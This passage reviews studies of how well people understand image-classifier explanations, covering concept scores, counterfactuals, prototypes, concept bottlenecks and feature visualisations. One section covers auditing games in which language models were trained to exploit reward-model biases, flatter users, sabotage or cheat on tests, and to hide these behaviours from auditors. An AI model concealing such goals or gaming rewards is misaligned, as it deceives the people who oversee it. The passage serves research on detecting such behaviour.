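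For cabs, the results suggested that the networks relied mainly on the picture at every noise level, even when the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption and others on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results.

Each crowd worker judged a single network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, in six tasks that covered the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker saw four photos with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were from 1 to 10. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings for the picture and the caption either did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong one. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Comparing the two kinds of map would not have helped, because whenever one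 kind conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

The original study had no group with TCAV scores, although Yeh and colleagues mention one. Their summary also gives 52% as the share of users who were right, when it is the share of judgements that were correct. It describes one model that relied on the text and one that relied on the picture, but for cabs both models relied on the picture. Kim is an author of both works.

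A group given TCAV scores would probably have done well, but the comparison would have been unfair. The analyst has already reduced the possible causes to two, so a chart with one bar for "picture" and one for "caption" practically gives the answer.

### Two invented animals

People's knowledge of what cabs look like can also affect their answers. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by inventing two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Their program, Two4Two, draws each animal from eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays in an extended position. The other pair sits closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy.

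A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of the movable legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so an animal with a value between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either. A network would need other features to tell these animals apart.

Colour is one such clue. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, and the difference fades as the leg position becomes clearer. Block shape has a planted bias. When the leg position is clear, Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but in the ambiguous range the shape is random. Shape therefore gives a network no information beyond the leg position, though the network may still learn to use it. Background colour and posture (how the animal bends and rotates) are independent of the class.

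Because a program draws the pictures, Sixt and colleagues could draw the same animal twice with only one attribute changed, which is a much cleaner intervention than editing a photograph. The network outputs a single number, the logit, whose sign determines the predicted animal. For each attribute, they measured how often the change flipped the prediction and how far it typically moved the logit. They also fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute. The line's R² is the share of the variation in logit changes that it explains.

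| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

By the first two measures, shape matters about as much as bending or rotation. Only R² separates them, because changing the shape tends to push the logit in a predictable direction, while bending the animal can push it either up or down.

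The study counted leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. "Irrelevant" here means that an attribute has no consistent direction of influence. Such an attribute can still affect predictions, and changing the background flips one in 38. R² also measures only linear relationships. If both extremes of an attribute raised the logit and the middle lowered it, R² could be near zero even if the effect was strong.

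### Counterfactuals from an invertible network

One explanation in the study was a set of altered pictures. Researchers often produce such pictures with a separately trained image generator, which may draw changes that the classifier doesn't respond to. Sixt and colleagues instead made the classifier itself invertible, so that it can also run backwards, from features to picture.

The forward calculation turns a picture x into a list of features z = φ(x), and a linear classifier computes the logit from them:

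f(x) = w · z + b

Here w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. To change the logit, the researchers add a multiple of the weights to the features, which gives z + αw. The new logit is

w · (z + αw) + b = f(x) + α(w · w)

The change in the logit is therefore exactly α(w · w), and a target logit t requires a step of

α = (t − f(x)) / (w · w)

Running the network backwards from the new features gives the altered picture, φ⁻¹(z + αw).

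Suppose a model has two features, with w = (1, 2), b = 0 and z = (0, −1). The logit is −2. Raising it to 3 requires a step of α = 5/5 = 1, which gives the features (1, 1). Their logit is 1 + 2 = 3.

No step of the same length changes the logit more than a step along w. But w doesn't correspond to any single visible attribute. When the researchers changed only the leg position, the features moved at an average angle of 80 degrees to w. The angle was 85 degrees for colour and 89.7 degrees for the background. A step along w therefore changes the legs, the colour and the shape together. Viewers see what differs between a typical Peeky and a typical Stretchy as the network represents them, but not how much each difference contributes.

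### What participants found

Sixt and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They randomly assigned 240 people from a crowdsourcing site to three groups of 80. Everyone watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then examined 50 pictures in ten rows of five. All three explanations concerned the same network, which classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly.

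- The baseline group saw ordinary pictures sorted into five columns by logit, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual group saw the same columns, but each row showed one animal whose picture the invertible network had altered to fit each column.
- The concept group saw concepts that matrix factorisation had extracted from the network. Each row held five example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

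Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and earned £0.40 for each correct answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

The sorted grid is a demanding control condition. It requires only the network's outputs, not an interpretability method, but gives people much more information than no explanation would. In a preliminary study of 43 participants with usable data, only 49% recognised that colour mattered, which confirmed that the grid left room for improvement.

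After reading the written justifications, the researchers excluded 48 people who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the instructions. The remaining 192 answered as follows:

| Correct answers | Baseline (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
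| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would beat the baseline, but the difference of about four points was not significant. The differences for single attributes were larger. Counterfactuals helped people find the influence of the legs and colour, but made them worse at ruling out the background. The researchers had not planned these single-attribute tests. After correction for multiple tests, the results for colour and background were still significant, though only modestly (p = 0.033 for each).

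Participants' written justifications suggest why colour was hard to find in the baseline grid. Many expected every picture to fit the rule, and one argued that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while those who thought in terms of "more likely" handled exceptions better. A row of counterfactuals makes the tendency easier to see because it starts from a single animal, whose colour shifts as the logit changes.

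The exclusions may have favoured the two interpretability methods, because they removed 18 people from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group, but only 9 from the baseline group. If a confusing explanation causes people to write confused answers, removing those people raises their group's average. The small lead of the counterfactuals is therefore less certain, and the concepts failed despite this possible advantage.

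### Why the concept group scored below chance

The group scored 32%, below the roughly 50% expected if the concepts had been uninformative, so the participants were systematically wrong. Based on their error rates, 81% of them called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant, but only 46% called leg position relevant, even though it was by far the strongest influence.

The highlighting probably misled them. In this group, 20 people judged an attribute by how often they saw evidence for it, and participants commonly expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. One said that if leg position mattered, they would have expected only the legs and the end of the spine to be highlighted, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them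 matters. The layer that supplied the concepts also divides the picture into only 8 × 8 cells, so the highlights may have spilled over the edges of the animal and drawn attention to the background.

The concepts were also poor causal explanations. The researchers extracted ten and kept the five that correlated most strongly with the logit, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Squaring them shows that each concept accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in the logit. Even someone who correctly identified what a concept picked out would have learned little about the classification.

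The method may plausibly explain this weakness. Matrix factorisation finds directions that reproduce the activations well, whether or not they affect the output. Rotating the animal changed this network's final features more than recolouring it did, although colour mattered far more to the prediction. Reproducing such features accurately therefore depends more on representing rotation than colour. The concepts came from an earlier layer, where the relative sizes of these changes may differ, but the general problem is the same.

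The result is therefore evidence against these particular concepts and their presentation as highlighted regions, but it does not show that people would fail with TCAV scores for named attributes. A replication with concepts that affect the output more strongly would separate the problem with the concepts from the problem with their presentation.

### A faithful picture and a wrong answer

The counterfactual group's errors about the background have a different cause. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure the attributes of a picture and applied it to the rows of counterfactuals. From one end of a row to the other, the leg position changed by 0.66 on average, the shape by 0.62 and the colour by 0.44. The background changed by only 0.045, but 21 participants mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The group gave 13 wrong answers about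 the background, so noticing this small change accounts for nearly all of them.

Those 12 people read the pictures correctly, since the background did change and the network's prediction depends on it slightly. Their answers were marked wrong because participants could only choose between "relevant" and "irrelevant", and the answer key put the background below the threshold. The nine others who dismissed the change as too subtle had seen the same thing and happened to use the same threshold as the researchers. If participants had rated how much each attribute mattered, the scoring could have distinguished people who overestimated a small influence from those who misunderstood the network.

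### When nobody names the bias

The Two4Two questionnaire named the five attributes, so participants only had to judge each one, but an engineer checking a real network has no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Their example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray when the task is to predict the patient's age.

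They planted three signals in X-rays and dog photos: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They paired each signal with one class. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added it to inputs that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these inputs that the network then assigned to the signal's class. For example, if a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty" and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all signals and classes.

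Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the input contained it and the network relied on it. But they also tended to highlight it when a normal network ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a problem. They largely failed to reveal the blur. TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the analyst tested those specific concepts. Scores for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the network relied on a tag.

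Automatic concept extraction needs no list of concepts. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups them into concepts, so it can't find a property that never becomes a segment. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. The median ratings were:

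| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, spurious network | Informed, normal network | Informed, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores gave the spurious network a median rating below the midpoint of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know what to look for. The ratings are slightly more favourable to the methods, since uninformed participants with saliency maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. The explanations may have made people suspicious without revealing what was wrong.

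A one-point difference is weak evidence for either reading. Informed participants without explanations rated the spurious network a point higher than the normal one, and nothing they saw explains why. Willingness to deploy is also an indirect measure of detection. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of whether explanations can reveal unknown signals and argues that some may be effective. Detection requires a measurable difference between the explanations of normal and spurious networks, but people must also notice the difference and work out its cause.

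### Auditing games with language models

The list of possible causes of a language model's behaviour is practically endless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, summarises an "auditing game" in which Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams could still find a planted cause. A red team trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. Blue teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

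Three of the four teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team didn't have. This is consistent with the teams having read about the planted behaviour in the data, but four teams are very few. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without the data. The game also doesn't isolate the value of interpretability tools, because no teams had the same data without the tools.

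Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because participants who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and used many more models. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method.

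The investigator ran 16 investigations with each tool on each model. After each one it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by having an auxiliary model write many different plain-text openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. One attempt to make the models more honest by changing their activations reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have.

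The text-continuation tool worked best on models that had learned from documents, where it reached 86.6% after the weaker training against confession, probably because these models continue the text with something like their training documents. If so, the tool partly makes up for the lack of access to the training data, which would fit the result of the human game. On the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

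Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder tool returned a strong hint, features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In other cases the hint was enough, as with a model sceptical of AI regulation, where the autoencoder raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8, although two tools that only prompted the model reached 15. Human investigators or a more capable AI model might make better use of such hints.

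All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark doesn't test for false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did test for them in a smaller exercise, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. One person worked with an automated auditing agent to determine which of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide, which made this search much easier than the auditing game.

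## Predicting and correcting a model from a list of concepts

In most of the experiments so far, a separate method produced the explanation after training, so the explanation could misdescribe the model. Prototype models and concept bottleneck models reduce this risk by making the explanation a step in the computation. They compute similarity scores or concept values, then calculate the label from those numbers alone. The numbers therefore cause the label, but people may still misinterpret them or be unable to use them to predict or correct the model.

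### Comparing image parts with stored examples

A prototype is a small patch of a training photo that a model treats as typical of a class. ProtoPNet, a prototype model for identifying birds, has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. In a new photo, it finds the region most similar to each prototype and scores the match. It picks the species with the highest weighted sum of scores and explains the choice by showing the matches, such as a beak in the photo next to a beak from a training photo. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, it checks whether the photo contains a part similar enough to one prototype, and the results lead to a species.

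*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested these two models and two methods that produce heatmaps, which are saliency maps in colour. GradCAM highlights the regions that contributed to an existing network's prediction, while BagNet computes its label by adding up the evidence in its heatmaps. Each of the 19 studies had 50 online participants.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels of the same photo and chose the correct label, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The researchers left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. For bird photos, the results were:

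| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct label, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct label, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

According to the paper's summary, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing and were right only 40% of the time when choosing among four labels. Both figures are close to the averages over all methods, including tests on photos of everyday objects. The results behind the 40% average ranged from 26% to 71%, so it doesn't describe any particular method.

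Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations make people believe even wrong predictions. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 60% is due to the explanations. The researchers omitted this control because, with the species names hidden, the group would have had no relevant information, but it would have shown how often people answer "correct" by default. Their data better support the finding that participants could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. With ProtoTree, participants believed correct predictions only about three percentage points more often than wrong ones.

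A faithful explanation may also not provide what the distinction task requires. If a model mistakes a crow for a raven, a faithful explanation shows the evidence that led to "raven", which may look convincing. For the heatmap methods, participants also did forward simulation by guessing which label the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, GradCAM users identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but the correct label only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave them some information about the model's output, but little about whether it was right.

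Prototype explanations also depend on people seeing the same similarities as the model. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is practically zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant. The p-values suggest that each ProtoPNet correlation was calculated from only about ten points, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. The ProtoTree explanation is clearly true as a causal claim, because the similarity score determines the path through the tree, but its claim about meaning is doubtful, because people don't see the similarity.

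Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees probably doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor results. Their task was also easier than using the full model. ProtoTree takes up to ten decisions to reach a species, and participants had to make only the last two.

### One prediction through a concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction of a concept bottleneck model as

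ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into one value for each concept on a fixed list, and f turns these values into the label. One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. Another identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

In this invented example, a model uses three concepts, each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The score f is a weighted sum of these values, and the label is "severe arthritis" if the score is above zero. The model gives "bone spur" a value of 0.9, but a radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets the value to 0.

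| | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bone spur | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Calcification | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.8** | **−1.0** |

The label changes from "severe" to "not severe". This supports the counterfactual explanation that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had given "bone spur" a value of 0. The radiologist doesn't need to know the weights, because the model recalculates the label.

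A concept can affect a model's output without causing the condition the model predicts. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling. Correcting the model's value for swelling could improve its prediction of arthritis, even if making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

### Lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Three concepts are easy to check, but real explanations often use hundreds. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested longer lists on 125 online participants. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts, like the calculation above, but the researchers fitted them to imitate an already trained classifier of scenes such as bedrooms.

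Three groups of participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts appeared in each of ten photos. The software used their answers to update the scores of four scenes, and participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photos of each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model output predicted | Median time per photo |
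|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photos | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts present in a photo that participants marked. This share falls as the list grows, but the accuracy of the predictions hardly changes. All the groups did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. The lead of the concept groups over the example photos could easily be due to chance. The difference between 8 concepts and example photos is five points, with a sampling error of about seven points if the groups were about the same size.

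For the concept groups, each prediction in the table is the scene that scored highest given the concepts a participant had marked, not the participant's own choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the correct concepts would lead to the model's actual output, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures whether mistakes about concepts were serious enough to change the result of the sum, not whether participants understood how the model works.

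The paper's "upper bound" of 32 concepts comes mainly from a question about preferences. Participants saw how closely explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, then chose the one they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. That leaves 12% for 4 concepts, so nearly three quarters preferred 16 or fewer. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and recognition declined gradually up to that number, with no sudden limit.

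Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether models derive their labels from such concepts. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's features, and compared them with the scene classifier. They used average precision, which is high when the images that have a property are near the top of the classifier's ranking, and adjusted it for how common each property was. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts in its explanation, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "bathtub" (11.1%). Because the model recognises bathrooms better than bathtubs, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding a bathtub.

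The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network had learned to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of fixed features. Koh and colleagues found that linear classifiers got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained to predict them. Also, a concept that is hard to detect can still contribute to a prediction when the model does detect it. The result is a good reason to doubt a particular explanation, but doesn't show that it is false.

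The choice of labelled photos also affects the explanation, so a person who tests the explanation is partly testing the photo collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two photo collections. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with the other. Concept vectors for TCAV also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

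### Corrections that come from labels

Koh and colleagues imagined experts correcting bottleneck models, but simulated the experts with an "oracle", a program that looks up the true concept values in the dataset. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on bird photos also improved substantially, although it took several corrections for each. Radiologists had supplied the X-ray labels, but nobody looked at the model's concept values and decided what to change.

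The oracle has a further advantage on the bird photos. The annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority value for its species. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. The oracle's correction therefore depends on the species, which is the answer the model is supposed to find. A person looking at one badly lit crow doesn't have this information. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because the experiment assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

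Papers from 2026 still measure "human intervention" in this way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the benefit as

gain = accuracy after corrections − accuracy before corrections

with a limit on how many concepts may change. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a rise from 76.46% to 83.16% on bird photos when a program increases the value of every concept that the labels list as present. Even with these labels, the change spoiled 9.92% of the predictions that had been correct.

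*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that writes a caption for an image and then classifies the caption. When a program inserts the top-ranked concept of the correct class into the caption, accuracy rises by 12.2 to 13.8 points on classes that the model often gets wrong. This shows that the words in the caption affect the label. But the program used the correct class to choose the concept, so the gain doesn't predict how much a user could improve accuracy.

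### Corrections that come from people

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at Cardiff University in which people made the corrections. Participants saw the model's label and concept values, and could move a slider for each concept to update the label immediately.

In the first experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photos as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70% of the photos. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model read the cards and recommended moves. The groups differed in what they saw and in whether their model was accurate or less accurate. A strategy guide determined the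 correct move.

Seven of the 12 dermatology participants and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them. Furby and colleagues count a change as error correction if the participant moved the slider once, to a value near 0 or 1. By this definition, 48 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study and 83 of the 243 in the blackjack study were corrections. The rest were "feature adjustments", which include moving a slider back and forth to see what would happen.

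Slider use was associated with higher agreement with the model in blackjack and lower agreement in the skin study. On the blackjack moves where players used sliders, 76.7% of their choices matched the model's first recommendation and 83.3% matched its last. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to only four of about 60 moves. In the skin study, participants agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 81.8% of the photos where they left the sliders alone and 65.6% of those where they used them. Furby and colleagues suggest that sliders brought trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But participants chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mainly when they already disagreed with the model.

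The paper also reports an "overall" agreement of 78.1% for the photos with slider use, counting an answer as agreement if it matches any diagnosis the model gave along the way. This overstates agreement because there are only two diagnoses, so any answer matches once the model has switched between them.

Using the sliders did not significantly improve joint accuracy, meaning the accuracy of people's final decisions with the model's help. In the skin study, participants who used sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't 78.0%. Nobody diagnosed the photos without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped at all. The blackjack results were:

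| Players' accuracy | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| With concept values | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| With sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| With sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| With sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| With sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players were more accurate when they saw concept values than when they saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042). People who used sliders did better with the less accurate model, where there was more to correct, but each of these groups had only 13 players before the split into users and non-users. On its own, the accurate model chose the correct move for 98.9% of test hands, so players would probably have done better by following all its recommendations.

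The human corrections often improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the model's label. Furby and colleagues infer that people and models rely on different concepts. That may be right, since only 14 of the 93 changes in the skin study altered the model's label. But their measure includes people's exploratory changes as well as their sincere corrections, while the oracle makes no exploratory changes. The accurate blackjack model also had almost no errors left to fix. A fairer comparison would have people correct only what they believe is wrong, then have the oracle correct the same concepts in the same images.

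Corrections can work well when the people making them know the answer best. Furby and colleagues cite a text recommender by Mysore and others, where users improved their recommendations by 20% to 47% by editing the concepts in their profiles. Users know which topics interest them, whereas a dermatologist looking at one photo may be wrong about both the concepts and the diagnosis.

### When a concept value contains more than the concept

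Correcting a concept's value shows how the concept affects the label only if that value carries no other information. When the value does carry other information, researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose the knee model counts a bone spur as present whenever its value is above 0.5. It has learned to give spurs a value of 0.7 in mildly arthritic knees and 0.95 in severely arthritic ones, and to predict "severe" only when the value is above 0.8. Its concept predictions are all correct. A radiologist looks at a mild case, agrees that there is a spur and sets the value to 1. The label switches to "severe", although she only confirmed a spur the model had already predicted. The value affects the label, but this change isn't the effect of a bone spur, because the value also encodes severity.

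Training can encourage this. In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising

label error + λ × concept error

When λ is small, training rewards the model for putting any useful information into the concept values, even if this changes what the values mean. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee model, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. Testing only concept accuracy can miss this problem, as in the example with the spur.

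Independent training prevents f from learning such a code, because f is trained on the true concept labels and receives g's values only after training. On birds, the independently trained model was less accurate, with an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Some of the joint model's advantage may come from leakage, but joint training also lets f adapt to g's typical errors, so the gap doesn't measure leakage alone.

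Some models also have a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the label that makes up for concepts missing from the list. Setting "bone spur" to 0 doesn't change this connection, which may still carry information about the spur. If it does, the test would underestimate how much the model relies on spurs.

Even without leakage between g and f, a concept value can depend on the wrong part of the image. Koh and colleagues trained models on bird photos in which each species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds. The models got about 7% of the concept predictions wrong, compared with 3% in the ordinary experiment, which suggests that the values for wings and beaks depended partly on the background. Furby (2025), in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, links such problems to concepts that occur together in the training data.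 If red wings and black beaks always appear on the same birds, a network can use either one to predict both, and correcting one value won't reveal which one it detected.

### Corrections from people who are unsure

People often don't know the true value of a concept, for instance when a branch hides a bird's tail. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people can express their doubt. In the invented knee model, the label depends on whether "bone spur" is above or below 0.5. A radiologist who answers "maybe" could mean 0.4 or 0.6, which give different labels.

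Existing bird annotations recorded the annotator's confidence as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues varied the number assigned to "probably" and found that this could dramatically change how much corrections helped. They then asked 89 online participants to give probabilities directly. Each person described two birds in 28 respects, such as wing colour and beak shape, by dragging bars for the options they considered plausible, which produced 4,984 annotations in total.

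Most participants were reasonably well calibrated (options they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time), but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people underestimated the probability of unlikely options and overestimated that of likely ones. Collins and colleagues suspect that people ignored minor possibilities and rounded near-certainty up to 100% to save effort. The researchers judged correctness by the typical values for each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

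When Collins and colleagues entered these probabilities into the models, some corrections changed wrong predictions to right ones and others did the reverse. Models trained only on labels without uncertainty performed poorly when given uncertain values. Including uncertain labels in training helped, but too much uncertainty made the models worse.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem for improving accuracy than for testing causes. An experimenter can test whether "bone spur" affects the label by setting it to 0 and then to 1 and comparing the outputs, without knowing whether the knee has a spur, but someone who wants the right diagnosis needs to know. Uncertainty also makes it harder to interpret how people use sliders. Under the Cardiff definition, a dermatologist who sets "scale" to 0.7 because she is 70% sure has made a feature adjustment, so the study counts her correction together with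 changes made out of curiosity.

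## Predicting which occlusion lowers a unit's activation

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested people's causal understanding by having them predict the effects of interventions. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit in an image network to activate should be able to predict how an intervention on the image will affect it. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, covering the head should lower its activation more than covering the tail. By contrast, a doctor who moves a slider in a concept bottleneck model sees the new label at once and never has to predict it. The 2021 experiment also concerns the causes of a single unit's activation, not of the network's label.

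### Images made to excite a unit

The explanations under test were feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that an algorithm optimises to excite one unit as strongly as possible. The algorithm starts with random noise, x. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation a(x), then moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

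where η sets the size of the step. After many steps, the noise may turn into something like fur, wheels or eyes. Without restrictions, it usually turns into fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore suppress fine detail, or require the image to keep exciting the unit after a slight shift or rotation. The experiment used a popular version of the method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017.

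Many researchers believed that images generated to activate a unit show what causes it to respond, whereas natural photos show only what correlates with its response. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photos that activate it most will show whole dogs, so a viewer can't tell whether it responds to eyes, snouts or fur. The algorithm that generates the images adds only what raises the activation, so its image should contain eyes without the rest of the dog.

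Zimmermann and colleagues had several doubts about this argument. The restrictions that make the images readable may also change what they show. Knowing what excites a unit most does not establish how it responds to everything else. Even if the cause is in the image, people may not recognise it.

### One trial

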